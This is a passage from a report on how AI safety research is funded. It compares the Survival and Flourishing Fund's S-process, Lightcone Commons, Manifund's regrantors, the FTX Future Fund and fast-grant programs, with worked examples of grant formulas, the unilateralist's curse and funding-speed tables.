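| First half of 2020 | $0.8m–$1.5m | $1.8m |
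| Second half of 2020 | $2.5m–$3m | $3.6m |
| First half of 2021 | $9m–$10m | $9.8m |
| Second half of 2021 | $8m–$12m | $9.6m |
| First half of 2022 | $5m–$10m | $8.1m |
| Second half of 2022 | $8m | $10m |
| First half of 2023 | $10m | $21m |
| Second half of 2023 | $9m–$21m | $21.3m, including $9.6m organized by Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $5m–$15m | $19.9m |
| 2025 | $10m–$20m | $34.3m |
| 2026, main round | $14m–$28m | $64m |

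A funder using the S-process can spend more when the Recommenders find more good projects, which may explain some of these overruns. Also, the original 2026 announcement named only Tallinn as a funder, and Moskovitz joined later.

In that announcement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20m to $40m across four rounds. The main round again had three tracks and places for twelve Recommenders. The $64m in Manifund's bulletin is more than twice the upper estimate for those three tracks. The other three rounds covered climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each had $2m to $4m and its own Recommenders, with results due by the end of November.

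A round takes about six to eight months. Applicants almost always need a speculation grant before Recommenders will consider them. An independent researcher also needs a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that agrees to receive the money on the researcher's behalf. Large organizations can meet these conditions easily, but a theorist working alone has to find a sponsor before anyone reads the idea.

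### What the process rewards in applicants

In his 2021 post, Mowshowitz listed ten things that would help an organization get more money, but made clear that they were not the things he wanted to reward.

One was to ask for a lot, and the formula for the straight-line curve explains why. A Recommender's money keeps going to a project until the value of its next dollar falls to that of the best alternative. If the alternative is worth *k*, the project ends up with

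*x* = *c*(1 − *k*/*v*)

The grant is therefore proportional to *c*, the amount the Recommender thinks the project could use. Suppose the first dollar is worth 10 and the alternative is worth 5. A project that can use $200,000 gets $100,000. If it persuades the Recommender that it can use $400,000, it gets $200,000, even if its work costs only $200,000. Persuading the Recommender that the first dollar of the original request is worth 20 would raise the grant only to $150,000.

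A Recommender could avoid this by bending the curve sharply, so that the value stayed high and then suddenly dropped. Mowshowitz thought this use of the controls was rather dishonest. At the time, SFF planned to let Recommenders draw any curve that never rose, which would make it easier to describe a project with a definite budget.

He also advised applicants to be legible, meaning that a Recommender should quickly recognize what kind of project they had and how it would do good. Recommenders had little time, so they asked whether they cared about the problem, whether they knew the team, whether it had delivered before and whether anything might go wrong. An organization with a few modest results did well on these questions, while one that had failed at two or three very ambitious projects looked suspect. Mowshowitz saw this as a bias against the projects most worth attempting, which will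 probably fail but would do enormous good if they worked.

Ties to insiders also helped applicants, because insiders knew that the fund existed and what a good application looked like. A Recommender who knew the applicants, or trusted someone who did, had less to check. Although SFF has no formal connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, most of that round's $9.6m went to organizations with explicit links to it. Mowshowitz thought that such links made Recommenders more willing to trust an applicant. But very close ties could hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz could not fund Lightcone because he had a conflict of interest, and he believed this had cost the organization a decent amount of money.

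These pressures partly cancel the advantage that the algorithm gives to odd projects. X needs only one champion, but an evaluator must first spend enough time on X to become its champion. If all the evaluators are in a hurry, they will tend to champion people and ideas they already know.

### Replies and later changes

Mowshowitz's account is one participant's view, but a reader who had made grants for several years called it one of the most important posts for anyone interested in grantmaking in this community. Another thought that phrases such as "deeply, deeply wrong" made it hard to remember that Mowshowitz also considered effective altruism unusually good compared with the alternatives.

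The most detailed reply came from ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global disaster. A Recommender had objected that each year without a nuclear war should lower ALLFED's estimate of the yearly risk for later years, and that ALLFED had not corrected its figures when someone pointed this out. Mowshowitz believed the dispute had reduced ALLFED's grant. ALLFED answered that its source had already allowed for the absence of past wars, so a further correction would count the same evidence twice. A reader explained that the complaint concerned future years without a war, and ALLFED later revised its model and lowered the risk. Because one Recommender had published his reasons, ALLFED had a chance to answer and improve its work that most applicants to most funds never get.

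Five years later, Mowshowitz wrote that the core of the process was the same apart from a new preliminary evaluation round, though the tools were better and some of them used AI. He thought the opening sections of his old post were still highly relevant.

In 2021, each Recommender would have returned a substantial part of the budget if given all of it, so a project that was better than nothing had a good chance of a grant. In 2026, by contrast, Mowshowitz would happily have directed far more money than the round contained. A merely acceptable project now has to compete with good ones that are still short of money.

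The shortage of time had become worse. Recommenders had more than 200 applications, and SFF expected each Recommender to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application for someone who looked at them all. If twelve people divided the applications without overlap, each application would get about 1.8 hours, near the low end of what LTFF managers could give. Mowshowitz sometimes worked several times the expected hours and still felt he had far too little time. He complained that the procedures made Recommenders go through every application more than once, to little benefit.

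In 2021 Mowshowitz suggested hiring assistants to investigate organizations and check facts before the Recommenders began. A reader hoped for the same from both SFF and EA Funds. In 2026 Mowshowitz still thought SFF could make much better use of human help.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, announced a platform that opens the S-process to many funders at once. Evaluators no longer have to assign a value to each project. They submit a funding order instead. For example, an evaluator might fund project Alpha until the next dollar would do as much good at Beta, then fund both until Gamma is equally good, and so on. This keeps the part of a curve that decides where money goes. (Mowshowitz still describes the platform's evaluators as drawing curves, and the two methods can produce the same grants.)

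Funders can rank evaluators, projects or both. They can read the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing any money. Habryka suggests that a funder spend about ten hours learning which evaluators to trust, or about fifty choosing projects without them.

When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. Suppose one funder brings $3m to the round and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while another brings $1m and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the first funder pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second funder then pays the last $50,000 alone. A funder with a small budget can therefore support an odd project without matching a much larger one.

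Evaluators can criticize one another's choices, but neither they nor the funders can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. Lightcone can decline to handle a payment through its own charity or company, in which case the funder would have to send the money directly. Without vetoes, the process is still subject to the unilateralist's curse. Habryka accepts this because he wants people with strongly opposed views to share a platform and split the cost of whatever they agree on.

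The platform reduces the time each evaluator has to spend by not requiring them to attend meetings, look at every application, or work outside subjects they know. A new evaluator should still expect at least 40 to 50 hours of initial work, followed by 20 to 30 hours each quarter. Mowshowitz plans to leave out most projects outside his core interests. This specialization could work very well for a speculative proposal if an evaluator knows the subfield, since that person can spend longer on it. Otherwise, the proposal may get no further than the team that screens incoming applications.

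Applying is also easier than at SFF. The form has four required sections. The platform accepts individuals and companies as well as charities, and it can provide a fiscal sponsor for an individual whose work counts as charitable. Habryka plans a round every three months, with direct grants for some projects that need money sooner. He has dropped SFF's special tracks and its boost for Matching Pledges.

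Evaluators receive a fee of 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, and the platform charges another 3%. Both fees come on top of the grants, so directing $1m costs the funders an extra $50,000, of which the evaluator gets $20,000. Large funders pay less. Paying evaluators should help recruit busy people, and it rewards those whom funders trust. But evaluators earn no fee for correctly advising a funder not to give.

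The platform's evaluators are also not fully independent of each other or of earlier funders. Habryka named seven for the first round. Two of them, Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, had been SFF Recommenders in 2025. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which another of the seven, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded. Habryka and Caleb Parikh had managed the LTFF. Someone whose idea these people have already rejected may gain little by applying to the platform. But funders can bring their own evaluators, and Habryka was trying to recruit more.

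A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post about the launch wondered whether Lightcone was financially secure enough to run such a platform, because its recent donation drives had suggested it might go bankrupt. The first round attracted money quickly, with initial pledges of about $24m. Tallinn pledged $10m of this on condition that others gave at least as much, and Moskovitz pledged about $5m.

In July, Habryka expected to distribute between $15m and $25m and to announce the recommendations in late October. The $45m in Manifund's November bulletin was also a forecast.

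## Giving individual experts their own budgets: Manifund's regrantors

In February 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, appointed about twenty regrantors. It expected them to notice opportunities that a large funder would miss.

### The Future Fund's trial

The FTX Future Fund set out the rules for its regrantors in *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022). Budgets typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars and expired after six months. Regrantors had to find projects and deal with recipients themselves, and the fund paid them according to the volume and quality of their grants. Fund staff screened each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law. They were less likely to approve money for organizations that the usual funders already supported.

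By April the fund had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100m for them. The Future Fund's June 2022 update reported 168 grants and investments worth about $31m. Of these, 110 were for less than $50,000 and totaled $2m, while 11 grants of at least $500,000 totaled $23m. More than half of the regrantors had not made a grant.

The staff were pleased with regranting because they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and because it took less than half as much of their time per dollar as their open call for applications. They thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. This suggests that regrantors helped mainly by finding projects, and only sometimes by backing ones the staff would have turned down. However, the small grants made up so little of the total that the staff could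 have doubted every one and still reported 80%.

The fund planned to review the grants more systematically after October, but FTX collapsed in November and the fund's team resigned on the 10th. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had committed to. Fortune reported the letter the next day in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). The favorable assessment therefore dates from June, when most of the projects had barely begun.

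### Manifund takes up the model

One of the Future Fund's regrants was a $1m investment in Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company founded by Austin Chen and others. Chen went on to run Manifund. In May 2023 he met an anonymous donor, known as "D", who liked the Future Fund's program and wanted to pay for something similar. D contributed about $1.5m, and Manifund announced its first fourteen regrantors that July.

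D nominated five people, who could each direct up to about $400,000. Manifund chose the others and gave them about $50,000 each, mostly out of a general grant from SFF. Some had little or no grantmaking experience. In its review of 2023, Manifund called this "hits-based delegating", since a few excellent regrantors could make up for several who did little.

Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund published the names of its regrantors and let any donor add to their budgets. It also didn't pay them, because Chen suspected that paying regrantors had created bad incentives at the Future Fund.

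### From budget to payment

Manifund looked for 2025 regrantors with good judgment about people and projects, and ideally at least five hours a month to talk to recipients and write about grants (Manifund, 2025). It also wanted people from different places and subfields. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers, who already had ways to get projects funded, but made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy. Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000, so a separate budget let him make much smaller ones.

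People can also apply to become regrantors. Austin Chen (2023) reported in the newsletter *Manifund* that fifteen applications had arrived in the first week, and that Manifund had taken on two of the applicants and shortlisted four more. That summer, Chen applied for funding to give budgets to between five and twenty "offbeat" individuals, possibly with no ties to effective altruism. Manifund later listed a pitch for regranting among its failed fundraising attempts.

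Regrantors' budgets started at $100,000 in 2025. Donors could support the whole program, add to the budget of someone they trusted, or nominate a regrantor of their own. Manifund asked large donors for an extra 5% toward its running costs. It can increase a budget during the year, as it did in 2023 for Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who made nine grants.

A grant can begin with a conversation or with a proposal posted on Manifund's website. The regrantor chooses an amount and writes an explanation, which Manifund publishes with the project description, the sum and the names of both parties. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal, genuine and consistent with the organization's charitable purpose. Manifund reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason but says it will strongly defer to the regrantor. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though Manifund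 examines these more closely. After approval, the money goes to the recipient's Manifund account for withdrawal, within a week if necessary.

### Where the money went

By July 2026, regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1m to 201 projects, according to Manifund's data page. The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounted for 146 of the grants and $2.0m. The mean grant in that cycle was about $14,000, more than twice the median, because a few projects received much larger sums.

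| Project | Money from regrantors | Number of regrantors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | Strategy for a world with superintelligent AI |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | A new AI safety research group in Sydney |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | Online forums and a conference venue |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | Bringing newcomers into AI safety research |
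| Feature film | $100,000 | 2 | A cautionary story about humans gradually losing power |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | Interactive explanations of AI |
| Acausal research and interventions | $80,000 | 3 | How AI systems reason about agents they cannot contact |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | Training people to write about AI |

These eight projects received about $1.1m, or 56% of the money. Several came from organizations already well known in the field, and only the acausal research is clearly speculative alignment work that a large funder might overlook.

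A few people also made most of the decisions. Among the published grants, Neel Nanda gave about $450,000 and Joel Becker about $350,000, together 40% of the total. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made the most grants, 38, but they added up to only about a tenth of the money. Three of the ten people Manifund announced for 2025 do not appear in the published grants.

Manifund had advised regrantors to look for small recipients. It argued that an organization that has raised more than $1m probably has a public record and staff who can approach large funders. Paying for what a large funder would have covered anyway mostly saves that funder money. For this reason, Manifund was less excited about Hubinger's earlier grant to MATS than about his grants to the individual researchers he mentored there.

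But a well-known organization can still struggle to raise money. Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla, who both gave to Lightcone, said many of the usual funders would not or could not support it. Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what remained in his budget, though he acknowledged that he had meant to fund individuals studying AI systems that scheme against their developers.

### What changes when one person decides

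Regrantors don't have to persuade anyone, and they are personally responsible for the results of their grants. Manifund argues that both encourage them to make more speculative grants than a committee would. Regrantors can also act before an application exists. In 2023 Becker learned that Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, was unsure whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Long had not proposed the idea to a committee, but Manifund reports that Becker gave him $7,200, enough to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs.

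A regrantor may also know things that an application can't show. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland before giving $100,000 to Timaeus, the project Hoogland started. Adam Gleave gave $10,500 to someone he had mentored and still worked with, for an introduction to singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Both regrantors could judge the person's ability far better than a stranger could in three hours.

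The same relationships make it harder to judge fairly, and they limit who receives money. Manifund acknowledged that its first regrantors came overwhelmingly from the United States, particularly the San Francisco Bay Area. One reader objected that people who share a network will find the same projects, which defeats much of the purpose of having many regrantors. A regrantor living in Latin America replied that his location had basically no effect on his grants, and that knowing about different opportunities was what mattered. In 2023, Becker and Renan Araujo tried to reach further by offering small scholarships to nine people who were from China or had lived there, but they still relied on recommendations from someone they trusted.

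Some people whose work regrantors funded later became regrantors themselves. Aschenbrenner, by then a Manifund regrantor, gave his entire $400,000 to research projects supervised by Ethan Perez, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, who later became a regrantor. Hobbhahn also became one after regrantors funded the organization he co-founded. Recipients who do well may be good at spotting others who will, but making them regrantors also gives more influence to people the network already knows.

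Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. When Manifund launched the program, an anonymous reader objected that one of the $50,000 budgets had gone to Manifund's only full-time employee, who was married to Chen. Chen answered that they both needed to make real grants to build a good website, and that the main donor had known about the arrangement in advance. Some readers thought $10,000 would have been enough for testing. In another case, Becker contributed no money because he had a conflict of interest with a recipient, but he still influenced the outcome by recommending the project to Gavriel Kleinwaks, who gave it $41,700.

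Many regrantors also hesitate to act first, or lack the time. Manifund credited its large regrantors with initiating 5 grants and supporting 15 in 2023, and its small regrantors with initiating 11 and supporting 41. Each group therefore initiated at most a third of the grants it funded, whether or not the supported grants include the initiated ones. The large regrantors were especially busy, and much of their money looked likely to go unspent until several of them made recommendations in the last weeks of the year. Those recommendations exceeded the remaining budget, so Manifund had to reject two it would otherwise have approved.

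Regrantors can save time by following a colleague instead of investigating an unfamiliar idea themselves. After Hubinger funded Timaeus, Kidd and another regrantor added money partly because of his endorsement, so their agreement was weaker evidence than two independent assessments would have been. Public credit for grants can also encourage caution, since a failed grant to a stranger is more embarrassing than one to a respected organization.

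A reader who had seen both the LTFF and the Future Fund's program from the inside said he did his best grantmaking in a team and liked the LTFF's averaged scores. Chen agreed that voting made sense for large grants, perhaps those above $100,000, but preferred speed for small ones.

### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic judge decides for everyone, gets worse as the group grows.

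Suppose a harmful project has a true value of −1, and each regrantor estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. A single regrantor has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one. With thirteen regrantors, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.841¹³, or about 89%. If the thirteen instead averaged their estimates and funded the project only when the average was positive, they would fund it about once in 6,000 cases.

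Regrantors can reduce the danger by funding a project only if it looks clearly better than nothing. If each required an estimate above 1.2, the chance that any of the thirteen would fund the harmful project would fall to about 17%. A good project with a true value of +1 would still almost certainly be funded if all thirteen looked at it, but its chance would be 42% if only one did. The extra caution therefore most hurts the chances of obscure ideas, which may reach only one regrantor who knows enough to assess them.

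The caution is worthwhile mainly for projects that could hurt other people, such as publishing a method that makes dangerous AI systems easier to build.

Public proposals give critics a chance to warn a regrantor, but only if they notice the project before Manifund pays. Some dangerous projects can't be discussed in public, and Manifund suggests that people with sensitive proposals apply to other funders. Its legal review can stop grants that a charity may not make, but harmful research can be legal. Manifund can veto those projects, but it defers strongly to the person who wanted the grant. The Future Fund went further and screened every recommendation for possible harm. It stopped a few grants this way and admitted that it might have blocked some worthwhile ones.

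### Adverse selection

A regrantor who waits for proposals will see many that other funders have rejected. Suppose one proposal in five is good, and an experienced funder rejects half of the good ones and nine-tenths of the weak ones. Only about 12% of the proposals this funder rejects are good. Among those that a second funder with the same judgment independently rejects too, the share falls to about 7%.

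The reason for the refusal matters. If Longview turned down a $25,000 project because it was too small, the refusal would not be evidence about the quality of the work, and the chance would still be one in five. Manifund also points out that a large funder may like a project but avoid it to protect its own reputation, or may be wrong. Regrantors therefore need to ask applicants where else they have applied and what happened.

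Regrantors can avoid much of the problem by finding projects that no funder has seen, as Becker did with Long. Manifund's open call is more exposed to it. In 2023 the call drew 150 proposals. Manifund was glad to find some of them, but many seemed unlikely to achieve much or looked like a bad fit.

Public write-ups help later funders more than the regrantor who writes them. According to Manifund, these explanations gave Timaeus useful evidence to show larger funders such as SFF. But Manifund requires an explanation only when a regrantor makes a grant. A regrantor who studies a proposal and rejects it doesn't have to tell anyone, so the next funder may not know that several experts have already turned it down. Legal review doesn't solve this, because a weak proposal can satisfy every rule.

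### Plans for 2026

Manifund set out to raise at least $2m for its 2026 program and hoped for $5m. With $2m, it first planned to give ten to fifteen people $100,000 each and add money for those making exciting grants. With $5m, it could give fifteen proven regrantors $200,000 each and another twenty people $50,000 each.

Manifund later published a list of 34 people it wanted as regrantors and proposed giving each $50,000 if it raised $2m. That would spread the same sum over at least twice as many people. The list included earlier regrantors such as Becker, Hubinger and Nanda, along with investors, policy specialists and successful grant recipients. It also included professional grantmakers, whom Manifund had mostly avoided in 2025. Manifund now reasoned that even they come across projects too small or too strange for their employers to fund.

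Many of the people on the list had agreed, but Manifund said the list was not final. As of December 2026, Manifund does not appear to have announced how much it raised or whom it chose.

Under the plan, Manifund also asked employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets. It considered these employees some of its best regrantors, and many of them were becoming wealthy. Separately, Manifund invited anyone who could give at least $50,000 in 2026 to become a self-funded regrantor.

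Many donors keep their charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend gifts to charities. Most of these funds pay only established charities, which rules out independent researchers and new companies. Because Manifund is a charity, it can receive the money, sign an agreement with the researcher and make the payment. It can also arrange loans and investments in companies. Jueyan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund used Manifund to lend $400,000 to the research group Ink & Switch. Any repayment normally returns to the regrantor's account for further grants.

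Employees of AI companies should be good at recognizing neglected ideas, because they know what their own labs are working on. But they may be reluctant to fund work that could hurt their employer, particularly if they own its shares. A self-funded regrantor has no outside donor who might object if they avoid such work, although other people can still read their public explanations.

Paying for regranting this way would also make it depend on how well the AI companies do. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted in November that Anthropic had recently gone public, which should eventually make it easier for employees to sell shares and donate the proceeds. He also asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and one person he consulted put the chance at 10% or higher. Such a crash wouldn't affect money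 already given to Manifund, but it might affect promised future budgets.

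## Choosing how fast and how much to pay first

A researcher planning a six-week experiment may wait six to eight weeks for an answer from the Transformative AI Fund, or six to eight months for an S-process round to finish. Oliver Habryka complained about such delays in 2023 when he announced Lightspeed Grants, a faster program related to the S-process. Applicants can spend weeks or months not knowing whether they will be funded, then face the same wait again after a successful first test. The delay hurts small projects most because it can easily last longer than the work.

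A funder can shorten the wait by letting one person pay early or by deciding a whole round quickly. It must also choose whether to fund a whole project at once or pay for a trial first.

### Paying before the round decides

Lightcone Commons lets funders give budgets to "direct grantors", who can make grants immediately and on their own. Suppose one of them pays a project $10,000. When the next round ends, the first $10,000 it allocates to the project refills the grantor's budget, and the project receives only the rest.

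| The round allocates | Grantor's budget regains | Project receives after the round | Project's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

The project keeps the $10,000 even if the round rejects it, so the grantor bears the risk. If the round funds the project, the grantor gets the money back after a few months; otherwise, the grantor has $10,000 less for the next project. The platform encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors who chose well, and to repay part of any grant to a project that was narrowly rejected.

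The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has run an older version of this since 2022. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the program began with about 20 volunteers and $4m. It now has twice as many people and five times the money. As at Lightcone Commons, an early grant counts toward the round's later recommendation. If the grant is *Y* and the round recommends *Z*, the project gets a further *Z* − *Y*, or nothing more if *Y* is larger.

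The grantor's budget, however, does not refill dollar for dollar. Survival and Flourishing Fund explains the rule with an imaginary grantor, Alice, who has $200,000 and gives $50,000 of it to the "Beta Institute". After the round, software calculates how much the Recommenders value that $50,000, treating the most valuable dollar of the round as worth exactly 1. Say the answer is 33,000. Tallinn decides how much money to put back into all the grantors' budgets together, and the software divides it in proportion to these values. If his decision works out at $3 per unit of value, Alice ends with

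200,000 − 50,000 + 3 × 33,000 = $249,000

The sum she can direct grows or shrinks, but she never owns the money. If she is also a Recommender in that round, the software leaves out her own valuations.

### Guessing what the Recommenders will like

SFF tells grantors that the best way to enlarge their budgets is to make grants that the next round's Recommenders will value highly. That round usually ends before anyone knows whether the research worked, so the reward goes to grantors who predict the Recommenders' opinion, and a grantor who is right about an idea they dislike loses money.

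Suppose that a grantor gets back $1.50 for each dollar granted to a project that is rewarded in the round, and nothing for each dollar granted to any other project. One grantor starts with $400,000 and spends it all on familiar projects, 80% of which are rewarded. On average, this budget grows to $480,000 after one round and $576,000 after two. A second grantor starts with the same amount but prefers odd projects, only 20% of which are rewarded. That budget falls on average to $120,000 and then to $36,000. If the odd projects were the better ones, the evidence would arrive too late to help the second grantor.

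The pressure is weaker than this in practice. Under the same assumptions, a grantor who spent 70% on familiar projects and 30% on odd ones would keep 93% of the budget per round. SFF says grantors may back things the round is unlikely to value. It also changes its Recommenders from round to round, which makes it hard to cater to particular tastes. Since the S-process can fund a project that excites only one Recommender, a grantor doesn't need to predict what a majority will approve.

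Judging by the figures in Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the grantors paid out about $1.7m more in late 2023 than the round later recommended for the same projects. Much of this gap may not reflect disagreement. Orthogonal, an alignment research group, had a speculation grant of $275,000 and no recommendation from SFF's Recommenders. But Lightspeed had recommended $493,000 for it, and SFF took Lightspeed's decisions into account to avoid overfunding. The Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, is a clearer case of disagreement. It got nothing from Lightspeed, and the Recommenders thought $4,000 was enough, although a grantor had already paid it $70,000.

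Speculation grants also determine which applications get into the round. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications that past Recommenders evaluated had received one. The share of all applicants who get one may be lower, because most applications without a grant are never evaluated. A Recommender can add one of these to the round, but rarely does. An odd idea therefore needs a supporter among about forty grantors and then another among the Recommenders, and the grantor has a reason to worry about what the Recommenders will think. Lightcone Commons no longer requires a speculation grant.

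Speculation grants can also be slow. One can come a week after the request, but SFF promises no date, and a grantor may wait until two weeks after the round's deadline to compare all the applicants. Once a grantor approves, most recipients have the money within a month. Applicants fill in the same long form either way.

### The Covid-19 model

The best-known attempt to make a whole grant program fast is Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started in April 2020 to pay for Covid-19 research. They described it in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021). The application form took less than half an hour to fill in, and the first applicants had decisions within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers wanted to examine earlier results. For comparison, the US National Institutes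 of Health typically takes 200 to 600 days.

Fast Grants received more than 6,000 applications in 2020 and made over 260 grants from a little over $50m. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, each gave about 20 to 40 hours. That averages four to eight minutes per application, and probably less for most of the rejected ones, since at least three people read every application that succeeded. The organizers looked for projects that one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding, and did not require the reviewers to agree.

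In a later survey of recipients, 64% of those who replied said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. These recipients were grateful and could only guess what would have happened otherwise, and the organizers thought most might eventually have found money elsewhere. They estimated that some quite important work happened perhaps six months sooner, which mattered a great deal during a pandemic. For an alignment idea, six months matters most if the researcher would otherwise take another job and never come back.

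Forty-four percent of the scientists also said they would pursue more hypotheses that other people think unlikely if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. This is a reason to attach fewer conditions to grants for speculative work, as well as to make decisions faster.

Part of the speed came from limiting who could apply. Applicants had to run their own laboratories and already be working on Covid-19, so a university had in effect already checked their competence. A large share of the grants went to people at the top twenty institutions, although the organizers had given no credit for prestige and had expected to find neglected researchers elsewhere. An alignment fund that wants to reach newcomers can't rely on a university's judgment in this way, and eight minutes is little time to assess an unknown applicant with an unusual idea.

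Money could not remove every delay either. The program paid for several drug trials, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them.

### Promises since 2023

Lightspeed opened in June 2023 with $5m and an application form that Habryka expected to take one to two hours. It promised a decision in 30 to 60 days, or in 14 days for applicants who explained why they needed a faster one. Members of SFF's speculation program would make these faster "venture grants" from their existing budgets.

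About 600 people and groups asked for roughly $150m, and more than 200 of them wanted the fast track. On July 29, the organizers told these applicants that the time for venture grants was over and that any money would come through the ordinary round, according to an email quoted by Nnadi, one of the applicants. One applicant who got an answer within a week was still waiting for the money two months later because the legal and financial arrangements for venture grants weren't finished.

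The ordinary round missed its deadline too, although most unsuccessful applicants heard on time. Habryka had allowed a week for the funders to decide how much to give and through which evaluators, but then realized they would need about three. The number of applications had also led to administrative mistakes, and evaluators had to redo some of their work. Lightspeed eventually recommended 95 grants totaling $9.6m, nearly double its budget, with a median grant of about $55,000. The grants reached small projects, many of them led by individuals. One disappointed applicant argued that reliability matters more than speed, because people can plan around a slow answer if it comes when promised.

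OpenAI borrowed the Fast Grants name for *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10m program with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The program offered $100,000 to $2m to research groups and individuals, and promised an answer within four weeks of the February 18, 2024 deadline, which meant by March 17. OpenAI does not appear to have published how long applicants waited.

The program was open to people who had never worked on alignment. But its main topics were ones OpenAI was already pursuing, such as interpretability and using AI to help people supervise AI, so most of the work would not count as speculative in this report. Fewer than 2% of applicants succeeded, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched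 a safety fellowship*. The awards outlasted the team, since Oxford announced its own that November. OpenAI later gave £5.6m to UK AISI's £27m program, which chose more deliberately, asking 101 shortlisted applicants for full proposals and funding 60 of them.

In 2023 Manifund expected regrants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation, and its one-week payment time is measured from the regrantor's recommendation. Neither figure includes the time it takes for a regrantor to become interested. Someone who posts a proposal on the site may wait much longer for that, and many never find an interested regrantor.

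Several quick programs opened in 2026. The organizers of grantmaking.ai wrote in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that speed was their priority and that they would make the grants of $5,000 to $50,000 that large funders can't. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* gave July 13 as the priority deadline and July 28 as the date for final decisions. If the three named reviewers had split all 581 applications evenly over those fifteen days, each would have read about thirteen a day. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), individuals could apply without a legal entity, so they didn't need to find the fiscal sponsor that SFF requires.

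Leo Gao, an AI researcher, launched an even simpler program the same day he sent Manifund the plan. He asked for unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, and soon made ten grants of $10,000 each.

| Program | Promised response | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants (2020) | 48 hours | 48 hours at first, up to two weeks later |
| Lightspeed Grants (2023) | 14 days on the fast track, otherwise 30–60 | Some fast answers; fast track closed early; final awards late |
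| Superalignment Fast Grants (2024) | Four weeks after the deadline | Unclear |
| SFF speculation grants | No fixed date; one week at best | Most paid within a month of approval |
| Manifund regrants | Under a week from recommendation to payment, when needed | No average published |
| grantmaking.ai (2026) | 15 days after the priority deadline | 33 grants; timing unclear |
| Lightcone Commons (2026) | Two months after the deadline | Few direct grants planned for the first round |

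The Long-Term Future Fund did not claim to be especially fast, but its median time of 29 days, reported by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, was about the same as Lightspeed promised for its ordinary track.

Quick decisions attract more applications, and handling them takes up the time that made quick decisions possible. A short form at least limits how much time applicants waste. Fast Grants applicants collectively spent at most about twelve hours on forms for each grant made, and Lightspeed applicants spent six to thirteen. With a five-hour form and an acceptance rate below 2%, applicants would spend more than 250 hours per grant.

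Reviewers in a hurry also tend to decline proposals they don't understand. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from a program run by the blogger Scott Alexander, announced 42 grants from 654 applications. It included an apology to people with great ideas that the evaluators couldn't examine deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting. Speculative proposals are the most likely to be declined for this reason.

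### What $5,000, $25,000 and $150,000 buy

Two of Manifund's early grants give a rough price for a researcher's time. Rob Long's $7,200 grant works out at $1,440 a week and Joseph Bloom's $25,000 grant at about $960. Both are low compared with the Long-Term Future Fund's 70% of an industry salary, which would give someone who could earn $200,000 roughly $2,700 a week. The last column of the table assumes that the whole grant is spent on renting graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, at an illustrative $2.50 an hour each.

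| Grant | Time at Long's and Bloom's rates | Time at 70% of $200,000 | Computing instead of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 3½ to 5 weeks | Under 2 weeks | 8 GPUs for 10 days |
| $25,000 | 4 to 6 months | 9 weeks | 8 GPUs for 7 weeks |
| $150,000 | 2 to 3 years | 13 months | 8 GPUs for 10 months |

Most projects need money for both living expenses and research costs. OpenAI's $150,000 fellowship for graduate students provided $75,000 for a year of living expenses and $75,000 for computing and other research costs.

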